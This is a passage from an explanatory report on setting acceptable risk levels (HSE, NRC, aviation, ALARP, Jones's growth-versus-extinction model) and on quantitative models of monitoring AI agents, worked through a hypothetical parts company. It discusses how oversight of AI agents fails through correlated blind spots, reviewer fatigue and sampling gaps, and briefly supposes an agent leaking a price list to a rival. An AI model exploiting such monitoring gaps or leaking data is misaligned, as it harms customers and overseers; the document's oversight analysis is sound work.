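A regulator can set the level of acceptable risk for a whole industry by announcing a number. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it in a 1988 document on nuclear power stations, and in 2001 it extended its limits to other work. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as normally unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups.

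The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals as proportions of other risks. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the goal is at most 5 in 10 million a year. These goals weren't a regulation, but in 1990 the NRC told its staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough".

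American aviation has the strictest figure of the three, though it applies to equipment failures and not to a person's risk of death.

| Regulator | Event | Highest acceptable or tolerable level |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE | One industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| NRC | Prompt death of a plant's neighbour in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
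| NRC | Cancer death from a plant's operation | 0.1% of the risk from other causes of cancer |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

The aviation figure comes from a calculation in certification guidance. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New aircraft should do no worse, which allows one accident from system failure per 10 million flight-hours. Engineers then assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one in a billion per flight-hour.

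A risk limit means little until someone specifies what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rocket launches, where US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Overall protection barely changed, even though the new number is more than three times larger, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. Anyone setting a limit on harmful actions by an AI agent likewise has to specify whether it applies to one action, one agent or one year.

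Numerical limits are easy to communicate and give every individual the same minimum protection, however much other people would gain from the activity. But the limits vary widely between industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, acceptable frequencies range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between hazards. In a later edition of the 1988 document, HSE explained that the nuclear limits don't apply unchanged elsewhere, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

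Some limits come from political decisions. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is based on a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those sites just tolerable after improvements. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. Practitioners, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, also criticise how companies apply the numbers.

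HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British agriculture, forestry and fishing (apart from sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984, about one-thirteenth of the upper limit for workers. Most decisions therefore depend on what employers have to do when risks are well below those limits.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain uses the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*.

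In practice, HSE starts from good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine, and assumes that it strikes the right balance. The calculation matters more when there is no good practice to follow. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, inspectors look for a demonstration of ALARP where an activity is unusual or a disaster is possible. Many uses of AI are still unusual in this sense.

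Suppose the parts company runs driverless forklift trucks in a warehouse with 40 workers, and each worker has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by one. This risk lies between HSE's limits, so ALARP applies. The managers are considering sensors that would cut the risk by 80% for ten years.

- Expected deaths without the sensors: 40 × 1/20,000 × 10 = 0.02.
- Expected deaths prevented: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016.
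- Value of the benefit, at HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for preventing a death: £16,000.
- Highest cost the company has to bear, with a disproportion factor of 3: £48,000.

The company has to install the sensors if they cost £40,000, even though that is two and a half times the calculated benefit, but not if they cost £90,000. Having someone watch the trucks for ten years would cost several hundred thousand pounds, and even a perfect observer would justify spending only £60,000.

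HSE's document contains no standard disproportion factor. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, British nuclear inspectors suggested factors of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for workers and 10 for high risks. The official value of preventing a death has risen to more than £2 million. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. It isn't the price of a particular person's life. A real calculation would also include injuries and damage, and would discount future costs and benefits.

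The sum depends on how many people share the risk. If only 4 people worked in the warehouse, the company would have to spend just £4,800, even though each of them faced the same danger. Comparing only costs and benefits could therefore leave a few people in great danger, and HSE's fixed upper limit exists partly to prevent this. HSE also describes a technology-based rule, under which everyone must use state-of-the-art protection. If this rule applied everywhere, furniture manufacturers would have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

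Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. It is vague, since one honest inspector could use a factor of 2 and another a factor of 10. But its bias towards safety is deliberate, and the employer can still decline a precaution whose cost far exceeds its benefit.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The main decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, are whether to train a model and whether to release it. A risk threshold would limit how likely and how severe the harm from either decision could be. A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through a serious cyberattack, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

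Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release, even if imperfectly. To estimate risk, they would also have to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent those people are, and how well potential victims defend themselves. This information is split between governments and companies. Compute, the number of calculations used in training, is even easier to measure than capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter because compute is a poor indicator of risk.

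The approach they favour uses a risk threshold to help decide where the capability threshold should go. Imagine that a regulator allows a model to cause at most 0.05 extra successful attacks on hospital computers a year, or one in twenty years. Twenty gangs attempt such attacks each year, and a model with a certain hacking skill would raise each gang's chance of success by 2 percentage points. This adds 0.4 attacks a year, eight times the limit. That level of skill therefore lies above the capability threshold, and the developer has to add safeguards that prevent at least 87.5% of the extra attacks. (The figures are invented, and finding real ones is the hard part.)

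A company that skips this kind of calculation may set its hacking and biology thresholds at very different levels of risk without noticing. Koessler and colleagues also found that developers mostly considered whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely the harm was, which can make a threshold too strict. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate.

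It tempts the company to lower the estimate instead. Having separate assessors judge separate steps towards a harm partly prevents this, because none of them can easily steer the overall estimate. Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

At the end of 2025, at least one AI developer still had no explicit risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the developer 7% on setting one, because readers could only infer it from the company's capability thresholds. The paper recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk for each type of harm, ideally as probabilities and amounts of damage.

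The parts company could use both kinds of threshold. A limit of one wrong payment in 10,000 is a risk threshold, and a week's records would show roughly whether the agent meets it. A rule that two people must approve the agent's work once the agent can change suppliers' bank details is closer to a capability threshold, and the company can apply it before anything has gone wrong.

### Reasonableness

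Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino proposed a more flexible test in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). The European Commission's draft law required developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable if read narrowly. A developer can almost always test for another month or remove another feature, so this wording gives little indication of when to stop.

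They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits. Negligence law already has a test of this kind, which compares the likelihood and gravity of a harm with the burden of preventing it and the value of the activity. A reasonable company would probably phone a new supplier to confirm its bank details, since the call takes five minutes and might prevent a loss of £20,000, but it wouldn't have a lawyer read every email about delivery times.

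Unlike a numerical limit, this test can cover harms such as discrimination, for which nobody has a convincing scale. But it gives developers less certainty, because courts usually apply it after someone is harmed and have had few AI cases to work from. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised that calling a risk reasonable involves a value judgement, and wanted regulators to provide detailed guidance and people affected by the systems to have a say.

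### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones uses formal analysis to weigh economic growth from advanced AI against the risk of human extinction. In his simplest model, using advanced AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. The growth and extinction rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

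If society uses AI for *T* years, people survive with probability *e*^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk. Their consumption grows from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate. The best stopping time maximises

*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*)),

where *u* is the wellbeing that people get from their consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption adds more wellbeing than the risk of death takes away. Society should therefore stop when

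*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Jones starts it at 6, in line with American estimates of what people pay to avoid a risk of death. The right side is 10% / 1% = 10, so society uses AI until the value of a year of life reaches 10.

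How long that takes depends almost entirely on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists express as a coefficient, *θ*. At *θ* = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing cannot exceed a fixed ceiling.

| *θ* | Years of AI use | Income at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
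| 1 | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times higher | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times higher | 2.4% |

Economists have trouble agreeing on *θ* even for ordinary decisions about saving, and here its value determines whether society should accept a one-in-three risk of everyone dying or stop after a brief experiment. Whatever the value of *θ*, the model implies that society shouldn't start if the yearly risk exceeds 10% / 6, or about 1.7%.

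If better safety work halved the yearly risk to 0.5%, a society with *θ* = 1 would use AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. Strangely, safer technology would lead it to accept a larger total risk, because the benefits last longer. This is an extreme case of Fischhoff's point about options.

Jones also considered AI that cures diseases. People would then accept far more risk, because AI would also save lives. The model assumes a single decision-maker who knows *g* and *δ*, can switch AI off at will and counts only the wellbeing in the formula. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept much less risk of extinction than Jones's society does. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and it would be a mistake to use it to set a permitted level of risk.

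### When nobody knows the probability

Most of these methods need a probability, and even mature industries struggle to estimate one. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than the other, but after some recalculation the ratio fell to two.

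Estimates for AI vary far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% for a similar question, although people worried about AI were presumably more likely to attend. If a government set its limit at 10%, which would be extremely high, it would permit AI if it used the researchers' median but forbid it if it used their mean.

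Experience shows only slowly how rare disasters are. If an agent completes *n* independent actions without a disaster, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The parts company's agent takes a million actions a year, so the company would need three years without a disaster to show a rate below one in a million. The supplier will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

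Testing an aircraft system against the one-in-a-billion target in this way would take 3 billion hours. Engineers instead test components separately and install backups. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers can't easily do the same, because a second copy of a model is likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

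How useful a numerical limit is therefore depends on the harm. The company can count wrong refunds every week and compare the total with its limit. For a catastrophe that has never happened, honest estimates of the risk may fall thousands of times above and below any limit, so comparing them with the limit can't show whether the risk is acceptable. Numbers can still help people compare options. For instance, people may agree that one design is ten times safer than another even if they disagree about how safe either is.

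HSE responds to deep uncertainty with precaution. Its assessors don't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. They can construct credible scenarios, ranging from a likely worst case to the worst case possible, and choose protections as though the chosen scenario were going to happen, rather than estimate its probability. For example, they might assume that a suspect chemical does cause cancer and control it strictly. The measures are stricter when assessors know less and when the possible harm is harder to reverse. Under this approach, the parts company would assume that the agent will one day try to email the whole price list to a rival, and would keep the list where the agent can't reach it.

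Precaution can also cause harm. HSE points out that banning one solvent may lead people to use a more hazardous one, and Kalra and Groves's calculations suggest that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. People can also imagine endless worst cases. HSE avoids paralysis by requiring scenarios to be credible, but this leaves the decision to professional judgement, which seems unavoidable. A protection that takes as little effort as moving the price list is worth having under almost any estimate of the risk.

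### Who should decide

The managers of the parts company gain from fast emails, while a customer whose prices leak bears much of the harm. If the managers alone decide how much risk is acceptable, they will probably accept too much. British gas safety has the same problem. HSE put the average risk of death from gas at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. It still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, at risk.

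Giving the decision to those who bear the risk can produce the opposite mistake. *Risk within reason* argues that people who don't share the cost of reducing a risk are likely to demand extravagant precautions. For example, a customer who pays nothing for the clerk's time might reasonably want her to read every email twice.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds for frontier AI. Public authorities can, at least in principle, weigh the risks against the benefits. Companies have a financial interest in where the thresholds are set, and they may behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. But a regulator answers mainly to the people of one country, and harm from an AI model can occur anywhere in the world.

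Public involvement can also lead to rules that the statistics alone wouldn't support. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run certain outdoor activities, even though these activities had caused few deaths. HSE explained that society expects a very high standard of care from anyone who takes young people on adventures. One could call this an overreaction, or a legitimate decision to hold some organisations to a higher standard.

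The parts company has simpler remedies, such as telling customers that an AI agent handles their correspondence, offering them a human contact instead and promising to pay for any leak. The managers then bear more of the cost of their own choice, and customers who dislike the risk can avoid it. These remedies would not work for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the people it promised to compensate, which is a strong reason to leave limits on such risks to public authorities.

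## Models of how closely to monitor

Once someone has set a risk limit, managers have to work out how much monitoring will keep the agent within it and whether more would be worth the cost. A few short formulas help with both. The parts company's figures are again made up, because real detection rates and review costs have to come from experiments and company records.

### Expected residual harm

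Manheim and Homewood suggested their measure, coverage × detection × remediation, for organisations with no other way to quantify their oversight. It is easy to extend to the number of actions and the damage each one does:

residual harm = actions × share harmful × (1 − coverage × detection × remediation) × average severity.

The agent's 4,000 daily actions, about 4 of them harmful, might break down like this:

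| Kind of action | Number a day | Share harmful | Average loss | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to new suppliers | 20 | 1 in 500 | £5,000 | £200 |
| Emails that mention prices | 240 | 1 in 20,000 | £8,000 | £96 |
| Stock corrections | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £60 | £180 |
| Refunds | 740 | 1 in 800 | £40 | £37 |

Without oversight the company loses £513 a day. As before, the clerk recognises 80% of the harmful actions she reads and stops or repairs 90% of those, or 72% overall. If she reads 400 actions at random, a tenth of the total, she prevents 7.2% of the loss, or £37. If she instead reads every payment to a new supplier and every email that mentions prices, she reads only 260 actions. These account for £296 of the loss, of which she prevents 72%, or £213.

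The second plan catches about one harmful action every five weeks, compared with one or two a week under the first. A manager who judged the clerk by her number of catches would therefore choose the first plan, even though it is worse.

Severity also depends on how soon someone notices the failure. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits risk into the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the expected severity of that harm. An agent's failure can compound over several actions before anyone detects it, which raises both the probability and severity of harm. A wrong stock figure does little harm if someone corrects it within the hour, but after a week the agent may have ordered the wrong parts and promised them to three customers.

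An expected loss is an average, which can mislead a small firm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £1 million is an expected loss of only £1,000, even if losing £1 million would close the company.

### Several layers of protection

In the 1990s, chemical engineers developed a way to calculate the combined effect of several safeguards. They multiply how often a dangerous event begins by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Suppose 100 forged invoices a year reach the parts company. The agent tries to pay 1 in 10, the clerk misses 1 in 5 of those, and the bank fails to recover half of the payments that go out. The company then loses money to 1 forged invoice a year (100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5).

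This multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. In the chemical industry, a safeguard counts as a separate layer only if it is independent of the others and someone can test that it works.

Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% if their misses are independent. But suppose half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's real email account, so that every document matches. Both checks then miss the same 5% of harmful actions. They also occasionally miss the same case for unrelated reasons, which raises the joint miss rate to about 5.3%. Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot bring that rate below 5%.

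Manheim and Homewood draw a related distinction between reviewers who miss an error because people are fallible and reviewers who don't understand enough to find it. Further review helps only with the first problem. For example, a second clerk reading the same forged invoice may add little, while a phone call to the supplier brings in new information.

Shared blind spots are common in practice. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that research on programs written by separate teams to the same specification found that the assumption of independence did not hold. The paper considers AI systems built on a shared foundation model strictly worse, because they have a component in common from the start.

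*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured how often two AI agents were wrong about the same cases when both sorted 82,332 cases by seriousness. Each was wrong 19% to 20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many. Sending a case to a person only when the agents disagreed would have missed 57% of the system's errors, because those occurred when the agents agreed. It would also have missed 91% of the dangerous errors, in which the system rated a case as less serious than it was.

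*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that comes from being accurate. Using one model to check another may therefore become less reliable as models improve. A company that does this shouldn't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many errors get past both checks. It can instead plant fake invoices and count how many get through, although this only tests for tricks that somebody has thought of.

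### Deciding when to stop an action

The detection rate in these formulas depends partly on how readily the overseer calls an action harmful. For example, a clerk who stops every payment has a perfect detection rate. Signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians developed in the 1950s, separates this readiness (response bias) from the ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones (sensitivity). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs.

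The theory represents everything the overseer notices about an action as a single number, the strength of the evidence that the action is harmful. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The overseer picks a criterion and stops every action that scores above it. Lowering the criterion stops more harmful actions but also more harmless ones.

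Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion by comparing the expected value of each response. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, the overseer should stop an action when

P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The left side is the probability of seeing the evidence if the action is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless. Suppose that 1 payment in 10,000 is harmful, a false alarm costs £2 in delay, and a miss costs £2,000. The right side is then 9,999 × 2/2,000, or about 10. If 40% of harmful payments and 2% of harmless ones involve a change of bank details, the ratio is 20 and the clerk should stop a payment with such a change. If 30% of harmful payments and 10% of harmless ones have a misspelt company name, the ratio is only 3, so a misspelling alone isn't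 enough reason to stop a payment.

When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good overseer stops are harmless. If one action in a set of 10,000 is harmful, an overseer with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% will probably stop it, along with about 500 harmless ones. An action she has stopped therefore has less than a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful.

Whether that is too many depends on the cost of a miss. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the same overseer's best criterion changes as follows, with a false alarm still costing £2:

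| Cost of a miss | Evidence ratio required | Harmless actions stopped | Chance of stopping the harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 1 | 717 | 93% |
| £2,000 | 10 | 122 | 75% |
| £200 | 100 | 12 | 46% |

The overseer's sensitivity is the same in every row. The right detection rate depends on the costs, so 46% may be exactly right and 93% may waste everyone's time. If she has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, she is acting as though a miss cost about £12,000.

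Landy gives airport baggage screening as a hard case. Bombs are extremely rare, which is a reason to set a high criterion, but missing one could be disastrous, which is a reason to set a low one. People seem to be bad at balancing these when the target is rare. The clerk has the same difficulty, so the managers might do better to give her a written rule for when to stop a payment than to rely on her judgment of the odds.

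Managers rarely know these costs exactly, but Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, point out that they can use a ratio instead. One study of eyewitness identification treated letting a perpetrator go free as ten times as bad as identifying the wrong person, though many people would reverse that ratio. Lynn and Barrett also warn against judging people by accuracy alone. In one of their simulations, where false alarms were penalized much more heavily than misses, the most accurate criterion was right 84% of the time and earned 7.1 points, while the highest-scoring one was right 82% of the time and earned 7.5. Accuracy could be much more misleading at the parts company, since a clerk who approved all 10,000 payments unread would be 99.99% accurate.

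Applying the theory also requires deciding which actions were harmful. Langer and colleagues note that this is fairly straightforward for inaccurate outputs, but that people have to choose a standard of fairness before they can count unfair ones. Actions by AI agents can be just as contentious. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a company can't meaningfully measure its overseers' detection rate until it has decided what it wants them to stop.

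### How much one person can watch

Research on human-robot interaction offers a rough estimate of how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then has to spend on it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one user can operate at once. The usual formula is

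fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If an agent can work for 20 minutes (its neglect time) before someone has to spend 5 minutes on it, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can oversee, is 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the overseer attends to one agent, the other four keep working, and by the time she has attended to all five, the first needs her again. If she also takes a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time is 6 minutes and she can manage only four. Reported figures range from two or three people for a single robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *Fan-Out Revisited* that their model is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

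Under the simple formula, the overseer is busy every minute, which works only if each agent's request arrives just as the last one ends. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a request, where *u* is the share of time she is busy. With 5-minute requests, the average wait is 5 minutes if she is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80% and 95 minutes at 95%. Idle time that managers may see as waste therefore keeps the queue much shorter.

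Neglect time is also more useful for robots than for office agents, because a robot that needs help usually stops or wanders off, while an agent about to pay a fraudster shows no visible sign of trouble.

Reviewers also get tired, which Turan simulated with the same 125 coding actions, most of them hard cases. A program scored each action for risk, and those above a chosen score went to a reviewer while the rest ran automatically. If the reviewer never tired, and letting through the worst kind of action counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything. Turan then assumed a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but, after a certain number of reviews, becomes 2 percentage points less likely to catch one with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

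| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything for review was less safe than sending about two-thirds of it. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no human reviewers took part. The simulation shows only that the best amount of review can be well below the maximum. It probably also overestimates reviewers' accuracy, since real people make mistakes even when fresh.

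The residual-harm formula therefore cannot assume that detection stays the same when coverage rises. In an afternoon the clerk can read 480 actions, or 12% of the total, at a detection rate of 80%, so she recognises 0.12 × 0.8 = 9.6% of the harmful ones. If her manager tells her to read twice as many in the same time and her detection rate falls to 35%, she recognises 0.24 × 0.35 = 8.4%, although the company would record that coverage had doubled.

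*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can check whether the limit is right by tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch.

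### Choosing what to read

Since the clerk can't read everything, the managers have to choose a sample. A random sample gives every action the same chance of selection, so it is good for estimating the overall error rate and finding problems nobody expected. But it prevents little harm. About ten payments a year to new suppliers are harmful, and a clerk who reads a random tenth of the agent's actions will see one of them on average.

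Risk-based sampling focuses review on the actions with the highest expected loss, as when the clerk reads every payment to a new supplier and every email that mentions prices. Reviewers need some sign of which actions are risky. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated how much of an AI tool's output people had to review to keep errors within a set tolerance. It found that they had to review everything when the tool gave no indication of its confidence, since they had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut this to 49%, and errors stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work as well cut review only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors above the tolerance.

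If the clerk reads only risky-looking actions, nobody will notice when the supposedly safe ones become dangerous. After reading the 260 riskiest, she has time for 220 more. If she picks these at random from the remaining 3,740, she will recognise about one harmful action a week, so a large increase would show up within a few weeks. Random checks also mean that a fraudster can't count on small refunds going unread.

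Several papers from 2026 look for better ways to divide up scarce human review. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a company that uses AI predictions for many tasks but can have people check only some of them. The method starts with no information about where the AI is unreliable and shifts checks towards the difficult tasks as results come in. Its estimates were as precise as those from an equal division of checks, with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one case but only 4.5% fewer in another. An equal division may therefore be good enough for a small firm.

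*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, derives a rule that assigns the most supervision to tasks that the agent gets right about three-quarters of the time. Reviewers redo most of the work on tasks the agent usually gets wrong, and they seldom find an error on tasks it nearly always gets right. The rule has no term for the severity of an error, so it would assign hardly any supervision to the agent's emails about prices, which are harmless 19,999 times in 20,000, even though a single leak costs £8,000.

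Azevedo's formula for the minimum share of outputs to review is easier to apply. If the agent is right a fraction *s* of the time, reviewers catch and correct a fraction *c* of the errors they see, and the organisation wants a fraction *q* of the final outputs to be right, then

minimum share reviewed = (*q* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) × *c*).

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors, and the organisation wants a success rate of 80%. Reviewing everything would raise the success rate by 0.45 × 0.65, or about 29 percentage points. The organisation needs 25 points, so it has to review 85% of the outputs. If the agent were right 75% of the time, it would need to review only 31%. If reviewers caught only half of the original agent's errors, even reviewing everything would not reach the target.

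People who use an automated judge for some of the checking still have to find out how reliable it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the best way to split an audit budget between human labels and automated judgements. More of the budget should go to human labels when they are cheap or when the judge's reliability is very uncertain. If the two sources of uncertainty are equally large and a human label costs 100 times as much as an automated one, the best mix is ten automated judgements for each human label. If measuring the judge's reliability adds too much uncertainty, it's better to use only human labels, however expensive they are.

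### When more monitoring stops paying

Managers should add monitoring until the harm that one more unit prevents equals what that unit costs in labour, delay and lost uses of the system. If *H*(*m*) is the residual harm with an amount of monitoring *m*, and *C*(*m*) is the cost of that monitoring, the total *H*(*m*) + *C*(*m*) is lowest where −*H*′(*m*) = *C*′(*m*).

At the parts company, one unit can be one action the clerk reads. Reading an action prevents, on average, 72% of its expected loss.

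| Kind of action | Average loss prevented by reading one |
|---|---|
| Payment to a new supplier | £7.20 |
| Email that mentions prices | 29p |
| Stock correction | 4.3p |
| Refund | 3.6p |

Thirty seconds of the clerk's time costs 15p at £18 an hour. If holding an action until she reads it costs another 10p, each reading has to prevent at least 25p of loss to be worthwhile. Reading the payments easily meets this threshold, and reading the emails only just does. If the delay cost 5p more, perhaps because customers were buying elsewhere while waiting for a reply, the company should stop checking the emails.

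The random sample fails this test. Reading 220 stock corrections and refunds costs £33 in labour alone and prevents about £9 of loss. It is worth doing only if the managers use what they learn, for example that refunds have become riskier.

The same calculation shows how many people should read each payment to a new supplier. The expected loss per payment is £10, of which the first reader prevents £7.20. If a second reader's mistakes are independent of the first's, she prevents 72% of the remaining loss, or £2.02. A third prevents 56p and a fourth only 16p, so the company should use three readers. But if a fifth of the harmful payments look genuine to everyone, the second reader prevents only 72p and the third 7p, so the company should use two. If it wrongly assumed that the readers' mistakes were independent, it would pay for a third reader who prevents very little loss.

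Under an ALARP-style rule with a disproportion factor of 3, the company would keep reading emails until each reading cost 86p, but it still wouldn't read the refunds.

Monitoring also competes with other ways of reducing harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used 20 packets of work to compare a stronger AI model working alone with a cheaper model whose drafts were checked by a reviewer. Neither arrangement let any errors through, but the one with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long. In the residual-harm formula, a better model lowers the share of harmful actions, which may be cheaper than raising coverage.

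The same paper tested whether an AI reviewer would adjust its effort to the stakes. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking every line took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile whenever the stated error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched close to the break-even point. This was not the best policy, because partial checks were also useful.

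Each of these calculations assumes that the managers know roughly how often the agent fails. They have to learn that from its record.

### How long a clean record has to be

Under graduated autonomy, a company relaxes its approval requirements as the agent builds up a record of reliable behaviour. The question is how much a clean record proves. If each action independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

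(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 30,000 actions without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. By the same rule, 20 packets of work without an error aren't enough to rule out an error rate above 10%.

If the agent fails once, the company needs about 47,000 actions in total to support the same claim, or about 63,000 if it fails twice. Actions that nobody reviewed don't count. If reviewers miss a fifth of all failures, the company needs 37,500 reviewed actions with no detected failures, instead of 30,000.

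This test is strict. An agent that fails on average once in 20,000 actions is twice as good as the limit requires, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If nothing changes between attempts, a manager who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a clean run even from an agent that is too dangerous.

The right limit depends on what a failure costs. Approval stops being worthwhile when the expected loss that it prevents falls below 25p per payment. If a harmful payment loses the whole of the permitted sum, the requirements are:

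| Largest payment without approval | Failure rate at which approval stops paying | Clean payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 1 in 144 | about 430 |
| £500 | 1 in 1,440 | about 4,300 |
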